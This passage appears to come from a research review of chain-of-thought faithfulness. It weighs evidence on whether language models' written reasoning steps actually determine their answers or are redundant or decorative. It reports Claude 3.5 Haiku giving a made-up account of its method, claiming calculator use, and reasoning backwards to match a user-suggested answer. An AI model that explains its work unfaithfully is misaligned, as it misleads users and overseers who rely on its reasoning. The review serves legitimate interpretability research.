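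Reasoning models usually write a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter worked explanation before they answer. Fu and colleagues corrupted one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on nine-digit addition, corrupting the thinking lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 99.4%, while corrupting the explanation lowered it to 27.8%. The thinking could still have contributed to the answer, because the explanation was presumably written from it and already contained the result by the time the model answered. Similarly, the intact thinking could have supplied the answers on MATH-500, where corrupting the explanation lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 85.8%.

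The classification can depend on the choice of test. In 2024, Bao and colleagues classified GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain. A 2025 follow-up classified it as isolation, where neither the chain nor the instruction affects the answer, even though its accuracy was the same 94.6%. The classification probably changed because the follow-up counted only harmful interventions, so any gain from a correct chain was no longer counted. Random digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy only to 93.2%.

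### Corrupting one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), used a design closer to Lanham's inserted mistakes, on a much larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue to a new answer.

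Suppose that in one step someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, making 8, and the step is corrupted so that she buys 7 more, making 12. The model may continue with 8 without mentioning the change, which the paper calls silent bypass. It may point out that the number in the problem is 3, which is self-correction. Or it may continue with 12 and get the answer wrong, which is error propagation.

The table shows how often the error carried through to the answer, with the model's usual accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm.

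| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama follow the error more often on the sets where they are usually less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that the answer comes to depend on the written steps as a task gets harder for the model. They regard the differences within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have four options and were corrupted in the same ways. Gemma's rate of following the error there ranges from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts, though the second figure is based on only 54 continuations. Early errors carried through 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late ones.

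The comparison between the three sets is flawed because the researchers altered the written steps in different ways. On GSM8K they changed numbers and arithmetic operations, while on the other two sets they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. They therefore tested the missing combinations of task and alteration on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

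| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operations | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of corruption carry through more often on the harder task, so difficulty matters. The paper attributes 98.8% of the variation explained by its statistical model to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of corruption. This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where the kind of corruption makes a difference of 46 percentage points. According to an appendix, the hardest category in the statistical model contained only changed numbers, so the model could not capture this difference. Jia and Mu discuss the difference and suggest that changed numbers do the most damage when the task itself is arithmetic. On two other tasks, which involve logic and counting, changed numbers carried through slightly less often than false statements. The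 size of the change hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

### How reliable the labels are

Claude Haiku, a language model, sorted many of the continuations into the three outcomes. To check the labels, two people independently read 500 of Gemma's continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether the error had carried through, and their verdict matched the paper's label 96.2% of the time. On the three-way choice, it matched only 76.0% of the time. Most of the mismatches were continuations that the paper labelled self-correction although the model had never mentioned the error. Among continuations where the error did not carry through, changing Claude Haiku's instructions moved the share labelled silent bypass from 4% to 89%. The split between bypass and self-correction is therefore unreliable.

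The readers also found a fault in the BIG-Bench Hard figure. Of 35 continuations that an automatic rule had marked as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of the 14, the answer-extraction software had picked up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 60 continuations, the readers found that the error carried through in 6 of 25 on BIG-Bench Hard (24%), 4 of 27 on MMLU (15%) and none of 8 on GSM8K. The three sets rank in the same order as before, but the gap between the two harder sets is much smaller and, with so few cases, could be due to chance. The multistep arithmetic result should be safer, because its answers are whole numbers and the software compared them as numbers.

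The distilled DeepSeek model is an exception. It follows errors far less often than its accuracy would suggest, and less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking that comes from reinforcement learning, but the distilled model could only have picked up that habit by imitating R1. A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the right result from its thinking, if the thinking stayed in the text. Jia and Mu corrupted the numbered steps that the model writes after its thinking, as Fu and colleagues did with R1's explanation.

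Jia and Mu also probed Gemma's activations around the corrupted step and could predict with 86.2% accuracy whether the error would carry through to the answer. Steering along one probe's direction did no better than steering in random directions. Steering along eight directions at once, at the highest strength, corrected about a quarter of the answers that had followed the error.

### Recovery may happen in the new text

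A model's recovery from a corrupted step doesn't by itself prove that it had a silent route to the answer. Jia and Mu infer from such recoveries that the written chain did not determine the answer. They prefer their design to one that asks for the answer in a separate turn, because a new turn would let the model work the answer out again from the question. But their design also allows this, since the question stays in view while the model continues its chain, and the continuation gives it more room to write. A model that reads "5 + 7 = 12" can look back at the question, find the 3 and write the correct sum in its next line, which replaces the corrupted step with more written reasoning.

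GPT-4's results on GSM8K suggest that something like this happens often. It got 93.2% of the problems right with random digits in its chain, but only 49.6% when it had to answer without a chain. The silent route available at the start of a problem cannot explain the difference. GPT-4 may have corrected the numbers in new text, or used the words left in the chain, which still described which quantities to combine. Zhou and colleagues' results with false corrections also suggest this. Their model seldom recovered when it had to answer at once, but nearly always did when it could keep writing.

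von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how much extra writing a recovery takes. They altered the chains of nine reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. The changes included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models did so more reliably. After some of these changes, however, the chains grew by more than 200%. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" often came before a recovery. When the researchers paraphrased the chains, which removed many of these expressions, the chains became shorter and the answers less accurate. Much of the repair evidently takes place in writing.

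*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes between cases where a model recovers from an error in its written reasoning and names the error, and cases where it recovers without naming it. It treats only the second kind as unfaithful. This distinction is sensible for judging what a reader learns from the chain, but it doesn't show whether the model made the correction silently or in writing, since a model can redo a sum in writing without mentioning that the earlier version was wrong.

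Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, report what look like stronger cases of silent recovery. They planted an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at an intermediate step and let the model finish thinking. In one example, the model's thinking carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. On GSM8K, the three distilled R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of runs and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of runs.

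Phan and colleagues attribute the recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. To test whether the model simply solves the problem again after it stops thinking, they hid the question, and the recoveries persisted. But a model without the question could redo the sum from the corrupted chain, because a line that reads "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the 3 and the 4. Reasoning models also tend to write out a short solution after their thinking, which gives them another chance to redo the sum in writing.

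Phan and colleagues found such recoveries in at most 1.9% of runs with unaltered chains, but most of those runs contained no error to recover from. Among the GSM8K runs where the thinking ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model, still far below the rate for planted errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also looked for errors that models had made and then silently corrected. It found them only where the model had probably seen the question during training, and recalling a memorised answer is also a way of reaching it silently.

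Models' own errors and the errors researchers plant tend to occur on different questions. Models make their own errors mostly on problems near the limit of their ability, where they are less likely to have another way to reach the answer. Researchers plant errors in the written reasoning for problems the model can usually solve, where it often does have another way.

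## Do the silent and written routes run at the same time inside the model?

A model that recovers from a planted error may already have had the answer, or it may have redone the work in its next few lines. The text alone often can't show which, so some researchers trace the answer through the model's components to see where it came from.

Attention heads matter most here because they are the only parts of the model that move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information to the current token, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. If the silent and written routes are both active, some heads should draw on the question, others should draw on the written reasoning, and both groups should make the same answer more likely.

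Finding both groups would show that both routes are active. To show that each is sufficient on its own, researchers would need to cut off each route in turn and get the same answer both times. No study has yet shown this for a single question in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Most of the evidence comes from small models, and much of it is averaged over many questions.

### Tracing words to their sources in Llama-2

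Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for parallel routes in Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, using puzzles about made-up creatures. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It can't have memorised facts about invented creatures, so it has to use the text it is given. After six worked examples, the model writes a chain of five short sentences in a fixed format.

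The researchers split the chain into ten subtasks, two per sentence. In each sentence, the model first chooses what to write about and then completes the statement by copying a fact from the question or inferring a new one.

| Sentence | Subtasks | Do heads collect the next word from the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus | 0 (choose), 1 (copy) | No |
| Lempuses are tumpuses | 2 (choose), 3 (copy) | No |
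| Max is a tumpus | 4 (choose), 5 (infer) | Yes, especially in subtask 5 |
| Tumpuses are bright | 6 (choose), 7 (copy) | No |
| Max is bright | 8 (choose), 9 (infer) | Yes |

To narrow the search for the heads involved, Dutta and colleagues replaced the outputs of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads, depending on the subtask, with average values. With only the remaining heads intact, the model still produced 88% to 100% of the words that the full model got right. They then converted each remaining head's output into token probabilities, much as a logit lens does for a whole layer. Several heads simultaneously favoured the correct next word, and all of these answer-writing heads were in the 16th layer or later, roughly the upper half of the model.

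The researchers worked backwards from each answer-writing head. They found the token that the head gave the most weight, checked which word the activations there favoured, and looked for earlier heads that had written that information. They repeated this until they reached the bottom layer or the first token of the text.

Their main example is a puzzle in which lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are rompuses, rompuses are blue and Max is a lempus. The model has written that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and has begun a third sentence with "Max is". The next word should be "tumpus", which appears in both the question and the model's second sentence. The traces for this subtask include heads that attend to each occurrence.

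In a similar puzzle about someone called Stella, three heads wrote the first part of "jompus". Of the heads feeding them, four collected the word from the question and four from the chain. When the model was still writing its first sentence about Stella, the chain did not yet contain the word, and eight heads collected it from the question. In other traces, some heads collected words from the worked examples, where the same creatures appear in different roles. Even when those heads found the right word, they took it from the wrong reasoning, and they became rarer as the chain went on.

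Here two sources feed the next word of the chain of thought, and none of the ten subtasks is the final "True" or "False". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* summarises the study as showing that models solve a problem through shortcuts while also following the steps, which is more than the traces show.

The traces also can't show whether either source was enough on its own. Dutta and colleagues left every route switched on to avoid triggering self-repair, so they never tested whether the four heads attending to the question could have produced "jompus" without the four attending to the chain. A head that attends to a word in the chain may also pick up information from the question, since the activations at that word can hold both.

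The study covers one model, which got every step and the final verdict right on only 35.9% of these puzzles. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual memory. For 7 times 8, the main silent route is probably recalling a memorised product, which this method would miss.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related division of labour in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models, where attention heads that read rules and facts pass them to heads that make decisions. It measured how one head affects another, which gives stronger evidence than following attention weights.

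Two sources can also contribute jointly to one output, with neither being redundant. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that judges whether one statement, A, leads to another, F. At the end, one attention link copies F from the question, and others check whether F appears in the chain the model has written. The model needs both to answer.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

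Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influence one another and the output. They tested the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

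When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and gets roughly 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised entry for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Haiku gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have been a written route to the answer. Both arithmetic paths are silent, and they show that parallel paths aren't always redundant. Neither path is enough by itself, because many numbers are close to 92 and many end in 5.

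A question about Dallas comes closer to redundancy, though both paths are again silent. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The direct link was too weak to override a two-step path to a different answer, but it might have been enough to produce "Austin" if that path had been missing.

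Lindsey and colleagues also examined three written chains:

- In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it computing the square root of 64.
- In the second, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, and the graph shows no sign of any calculation, so it was probably guessing.
- In the third, it needed the same cosine and was going to multiply it by 5, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

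When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning changed to reach the new number. In the square-root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

When the user suggested the answer 4, Haiku could reach 4 at the end of its reasoning either by multiplying the 0.8 it had written by 5 or by copying the user's number. The graph shows why Haiku wrote 0.8, but not which method it used for the final answer.

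To work backwards from 4, Haiku needed the number 5, which the graph traces to both the user's prompt and the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in its own chain. Suppressing the features for 5 moved the output away from 0.8, so Haiku was using the number. But this test suppressed the features themselves rather than one source at a time, so it can't show whether either source alone would have been enough.

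These graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The method also takes the attention weights as given rather than explaining them. This is a serious gap here, because those weights help determine how much an answer draws on the question and how much on the chain. In September 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* still described such work as limited to small case studies that are hard to scale.

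### Blocking attention to the question or the chain

Researchers can also stop the model from reading one source when it answers and see what remains. This doesn't fully separate the two routes, because a model blocked from reading the question can still read any silent results stored at the chain's tokens.

*CASE* (2026) hid some or all of each question from Llama 3.1 8B while it gave its final answer. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps. Accuracy was highest with 80% of the question hidden, so the model evidently didn't need most of the question once it had written its reasoning. Accuracy fell when the whole question was hidden, but the written reasoning alone may not have made clear which claim to judge, so the fall doesn't show that the reasoning was insufficient. The masking was part of a method for making answers depend more on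 the written reasoning, so ordinary models may behave differently.

*When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) restricted how much reasoning models could attend to the question, which made some of them skip their written thinking. On the GSM8K problems where this happened, QwQ-32B got 16 of 47 right, while a 14-billion-parameter distilled model got 15 of 19. The restriction weakened both routes, because it shortened the written reasoning and limited access to the question.

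*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of written tokens. When the researchers stopped the answer token from reading the six unwritten steps and the markers around them, but still let it read the question, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The direct path from the question was therefore not enough for the model to answer accurately. This is only an analogy for written reasoning, where the model may behave differently.

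Blocking had much less effect in an experiment with filler tokens. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3-235B got 70.3% of four-digit multiplications right with filler before the answer, and the main interventions that blocked attention changed this by at most one or two percentage points. The benefit of the filler seems to come through several paths. Silent routes can therefore be redundant, and a small effect from blocking one path doesn't show that the model wasn't using it.

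Attention weights alone are weaker evidence, because a model can attend to a step without using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that the final answer token gave an average of 29% of its attention to the chain and 71% to the question. When the researchers compared real chains with chains whose sentences they had shuffled, their attention measure differed by 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that both models respond to the chain's content and not just its position. Yet the paper also describes some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning as decorative. Redundancy could explain both findings, since a model could read its whole chain and still not need every step.

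### Replacing the activations at the chain

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, left the question in place and replaced the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from a run without a chain. They did this one layer at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the chain. If Δ_chain and Δ_control are the two falls, the score for a layer is roughly

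$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

A score of 0 means the chain's tokens mattered no more than the others, and a score of 1 means only the chain's tokens mattered. The researchers set the score to 0 when both falls were tiny. On StrategyQA, the average across layers ranged from 0.123 for a small Phi model to 0 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained specifically to reason, scored 0.082, while the larger phi-4 scored 0.0065.

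Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model bypassed its chain. The model may have read the chain in lower layers and already moved the information to other tokens. An overdetermined answer could also score near zero, because the silent route would keep the answer's probability high. The figures also need caution, because the paper lists identical results for two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like an error.

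Copying activations in the other direction, from a run with a written chain into a run without one, tests whether they are enough to produce the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, activations from verbs and names led to the right answer more often than those from mathematical tokens. If the copied activations held only a written result, the mathematical tokens should have worked best, so the model probably stores more at these positions than the words written there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) extends this copying to individual attention heads across the whole chain.

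In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, either to answer directly or to write a chain of reasoning first. They used causal tracing, which disturbs a model's input and then restores activations one place at a time to find which ones recover the answer. On two-step lookups, the direct-answer model got none of the new cases right, and tracing the chain-writing model showed clearly which tokens its answer depended on. On comparisons of three items, the direct-answer model got 91% right, and no place stood out in the chain-writing model. An answer with several sources would produce this pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation, because no place stood out for sorting either, where the direct-answer model got only 18% right with three items.

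### Setting memory against the chain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, steered the two routes towards different answers to see which one the model would follow. They tested distilled R1 models, Qwen3 models and Phi-4 reasoning models on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer. They altered the silent route by training the model to associate a question with a particular wrong answer. They altered the written route by adding a misleading cue to the end of the model's original chain of thought, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B.

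Each change on its own altered some answers in every setting. When both pointed to the same wrong answer, they changed the model's answer more often than either did alone. When they pointed to different wrong answers, some of the model's answers followed the memory and others followed the cue, which Wang and colleagues call a "tug-of-war". In that test, the supplied chain supported the original answer and the cue supported a different wrong one, so when the model gave the newly memorised answer, it must have come from memory. Both changes had less effect on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, and less effect on larger models.

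Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memory operate simultaneously, but the success rates don't establish that they do so on any single question. Suppose planting a memory changes the answer on 30% of questions and the cue changes it on a different 20%. Applying both interventions would then change 50%, even if the model never used both routes on the same question.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) divides a hint's influence into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the answer's probability when the model sees the hint but keeps the chain of thought it would have written without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the model doesn't see the hint but has the chain it would have written after seeing it. The paper found an indirect effect even for chains that never mentioned the hint, so a hint can influence the answer both directly and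 through the chain. Both effects are averages, and a hint can shift the answer's probability by both paths without being enough to determine the answer by either one.

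## How can a test tell a redundant step from an idle one?

Deleting a written step can't show whether it is redundant or idle, because the answer would stay the same in either case. Similarly, if two marksmen both hit a victim, removing one of them would not save the victim. Deletion is a "but-for" test of whether the outcome would have been different without one factor. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how this test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but notes that it misses too many causes.

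### Deleting the chain with the silent route blocked

The deletion test needs a second condition, in which the silent route is disabled. Suppose each working route independently gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and the model answers correctly if at least one does. If the written chain is redundant, both routes fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the model is right with probability 0.99. If the chain is idle, only the silent route counts, and the model is right with probability 0.9. Ignoring lucky guesses, disabling the silent route lowers that probability to 0.9 if the chain is redundant and to 0 if it is idle.

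| | Silent route intact | Silent route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant chain, kept | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Redundant chain, deleted | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Cost of deleting it** | **0.09** | **0.90** |
| Idle chain, kept | 0.90 | 0 |
| Idle chain, deleted | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Cost of deleting it** | **0** | **0** |

With the silent route intact, deleting a redundant chain lowers accuracy by only 0.09 more than deleting an idle one. This difference shrinks as the silent route improves. If that route were right 99% of the time, deleting the redundant chain would lower accuracy by 0.009, which a test on a few hundred questions could easily miss. The difference also shrinks if both routes tend to succeed on the same easy questions, as they probably do. If they succeeded on exactly the same 90%, deleting the redundant chain wouldn't change accuracy. With the silent route blocked, deleting the redundant chain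 lowers accuracy by 0.9 in all these cases.

The difference between the two drops in accuracy is 0.81, the share of questions on which both routes would have reached the right answer. The double test therefore estimates how often each route is enough on its own, but it can't show that both were active in an ordinary run. If the written route started only when the silent one failed, blocking the silent route would activate it, and the right-hand column would look the same. Ruling that out requires looking inside the model during an ordinary run, as Dutta and colleagues did when they traced words to the question and the chain.

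Blocking the silent route is also difficult in practice. *CASE* hides the question from the answer tokens, but a silently computed result stored at the token "56" would still reach them. The paper counts any such stored information as part of the chain.

A stricter method is to remove the question and have the model read the chain afresh, so that the activations carry nothing over from the question. In the paper, this gave lower accuracy and faithfulness than blocking attention. It can also leak information from the question, because chains tend to restate it. A model that reads "7 times 8 is 56" can silently multiply 7 by 8 again. A clean test would have to hide the 7 and the 8 wherever they occur and leave only "56" and "more than 50?".

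Wang and colleagues came closest to a double intervention by altering both the model's memory and its chain. But they redirected the silent route towards a wrong answer rather than switching it off, so their experiment has no equivalent of the right-hand column. The altered memory also affected the written route. Some of the new chains written by the retrained models supported the planted answer, especially in distilled models.

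### What a planted chain can show

Planting a false chain is much easier than blocking the silent route. If the answer changes, as it did when Jia and Mu's models carried a corrupted step through to the end, the model can use text in that position. This does not show whether the model was using its own text before the alteration. There is some reason to think it was, because the model has to process a number before a conflict with that number can affect anything. But a conflict might also trigger computation that would not happen if the silent and written results agreed.

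Dyrkolbotn proposes a rule for cases like this, the "principle of presumption". Roughly, a possible cause counts as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something preempted it. Under this rule, if a model can use a written step and the step supports its answer, the burden of proof is on anyone who calls the step idle.

### When other written steps are the backup

In a long chain, a step can also be redundant with other steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from four models' solutions to MATH-500 problems. At every level of difficulty, deleting a step left the answer that a judge model drew from the remaining steps unchanged for more than 90% of steps. The paper calls all of these steps redundant, though other papers would call them decorative on the same evidence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026),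 altering one step at a time also revealed little, and the paper suggests that the model recovers the answer from the remaining steps. Its main experiments instead keep only a chosen set of steps.

Measured redundancy is lower when the test searches for a small set of steps that preserves the answer. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports redundancy of 0.58 on easy problems and 0.34 on hard ones. Asking for concise reasoning lowers it from 0.46 to 0.32. Differences in models and problems may account for part of the gap from 90%, but some gap is expected because, if two steps both contain "56", either can be removed only if the other stays.

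### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried to allow for this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them disturbed. They disturbed a step by adding a random amount between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it. If the tested step had no numbers, they deleted it. They then forced the model to answer immediately after the step.

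Let *cᵢ* be the step, *c*₍<ᵢ₎ the steps before it, and *a*\* the answer the model gives after its full chain. A tilde marks a disturbed version. The necessity term measures how much the step matters when the earlier steps are intact:

$$N_i = P(a^* \mid Q, c_{<i}, c_i) - P(a^* \mid Q, c_{<i}, \tilde{c}_i)$$

The sufficiency term measures how much it matters when they are not:

$$S_i = P(a^* \mid Q, \tilde{c}_{<i}, c_i) - P(a^* \mid Q, \tilde{c}_{<i}, \tilde{c}_i)$$

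The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{TTS}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N_i| + |S_i|\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. High scores were rare. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps written by a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model scored above 0.3. Chains mixed low-scoring and high-scoring steps, and most of the low-scoring ones were calculations.

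The second term is a real improvement on deletion, because it can detect a step that is redundant with earlier steps. But the question *Q* is intact in all four conditions, so the silent route can supply the answer every time. Suppose the silent route is right 99% of the time, and the earlier steps and the tested step would each be right 90% of the time alone. If any one of them is enough, and disturbed text simply contributes nothing, then

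$$N = 0.9999 - 0.999 = 0.0009, \qquad S = 0.999 - 0.99 = 0.009$$

and the score is 0.00495, just inside the range that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative. With the silent route blocked, the same step would score 0.495. An idle step would score 0 both times.

In practice, a false number can also pull the model towards a wrong answer, which would raise the score. The gap therefore matters most when the silent and written routes conflict and the model gives the silent route's answer. Excluding questions that the model can answer without a chain, as Scalena and colleagues did, would narrow the gap.

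Disturbing the earlier steps can also fail to remove the answer from them. In one of the paper's examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks its work. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth, whether or not the earlier steps are disturbed. But the earlier steps end in "cot *x*", which contains no number to alter, so the model can still copy the answer from them.

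The forced answer causes a different problem for early steps. If the model is still far from a solution, *a*\* is improbable whether or not the step is disturbed, so the score is low even if every later step builds on that one. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average.

### Pruning and steering by the score

Zhao and colleagues also ranked the steps by score and removed many at once. For Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Removing many steps together gives stronger evidence than removing them one at a time, because it shows that the discarded steps were not mainly redundant with one another. They could still have been redundant with the remaining steps or with the silent route.

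After training on 300 pruned chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, and its chains became shorter. The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but the token counts in the paper fall from 732 to 488, which is a third.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether steering could make the model use or ignore a step. They averaged the activations at steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average at steps scoring 0, and used the difference as a steering direction. For the engagement test, they took cases where the model answered correctly despite a disturbed step and added the direction at that step to see whether the answer became wrong. For the disengagement test, they took cases where a disturbed step had led the model to a wrong answer and subtracted the direction to see whether the right answer returned.

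The table shows how often the answer flipped at the best layer for each method. The first two models are distilled from R1, and the third is a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron.

| Model and problems | Engagement (random direction) | Disengagement (random direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |
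| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME | 39.0% (6.5%) | 91.2% (76.5%) |

General disruption explains much of the disengagement results, since random directions often restore the right answer too. The engagement results depend more on the specific direction. They could mean either that the model ignored the step until steering made it relevant, or that it was already using the step and gave it more weight under steering. Adding the direction raised attention to the step by 193% on average.

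A further experiment comes closer to separating redundant steps from idle ones. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where the model made errors in earlier steps, then wrote a correct check that scored low, and still answered wrongly. If a silent route had been enough to determine the answer, the model would have answered correctly, so such a route can't be hiding the check's contribution in these cases. Steering the model at the check corrected up to about 51% of the answers. This is fairly good evidence that the model had made little use of the check, although the earlier errors may have outweighed it.

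### The argument from too many pathways

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* argues that redundancy can't explain the lowest results of its deletion tests. Since removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of *k* independent, sufficient pathways, the paper takes necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, to be at most 1/*k* as well:

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}$$

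When GPT-5.4 judged whether short reviews were positive or negative, its necessity was 0.1%. That figure implies at most 1,000 separate pathways, and two would be enough to produce it. The paper reverses the inequality and concludes that the model would need at least 1,000 pathways, which is absurd for such a simple task, so it rejects redundancy.

Two sufficient pathways would produce a necessity near zero, because disabling one leaves the other to give the answer. The bound is useful only when necessity is high. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a distilled model, had a necessity of 91% on GSM8K, which rules out two sufficient pathways on most problems. But the bound assumes that the pathways share no steps. If two lines of reasoning both start from the same written number, removing that number could disable both.

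The paper also has a sufficiency test, in which the model sees one step and must answer "based ONLY on" it. For GPT-5.4, a single step was enough 98.2% of the time. But this test's prompt includes the review, as the deletion test's does, so the model could have ignored the step and judged the review.

Some of the opposite results look like measurement faults. OpenAI's o4-mini recovered its answer only 1.6% of the time when given the review and a single reasoning step, even though the question had two possible answers and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The paper interprets this as reasoning in which every step depends on the others. It seems more likely that the software often found no usable answer in the output, which would also inflate the model's necessity score of 88.3%.

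### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts three probabilities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let *y* be the right answer, A_C the model's answer with its chain of thought, and A_C′ its answer with that chain altered or missing.

- The probability of sufficiency, P(A_C = *y* | A_C′ ≠ *y*), is the chance that the chain would correct an answer that is wrong without it.
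- The probability of necessity, P(A_C′ ≠ *y* | A_C = *y*), is the chance that a right answer would become wrong without the chain.
- The probability of both, P(A_C = *y* and A_C′ ≠ *y*), is the chance that the answer is right with the chain and wrong without it.

In the earlier example with two 90% routes, the probability of necessity for the whole chain is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency together is 0.09. But the probability of sufficiency is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, while for an idle chain it is 0. The probability of sufficiency separates a redundant chain from an idle one as well as the double intervention does, because it is calculated only from the questions on which the silent route fails. Selecting those questions has the same effect as blocking the silent route, provided that the chain works as well on them as on the others. That is doubtful for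 real models, since questions on which one route fails are probably harder for both.

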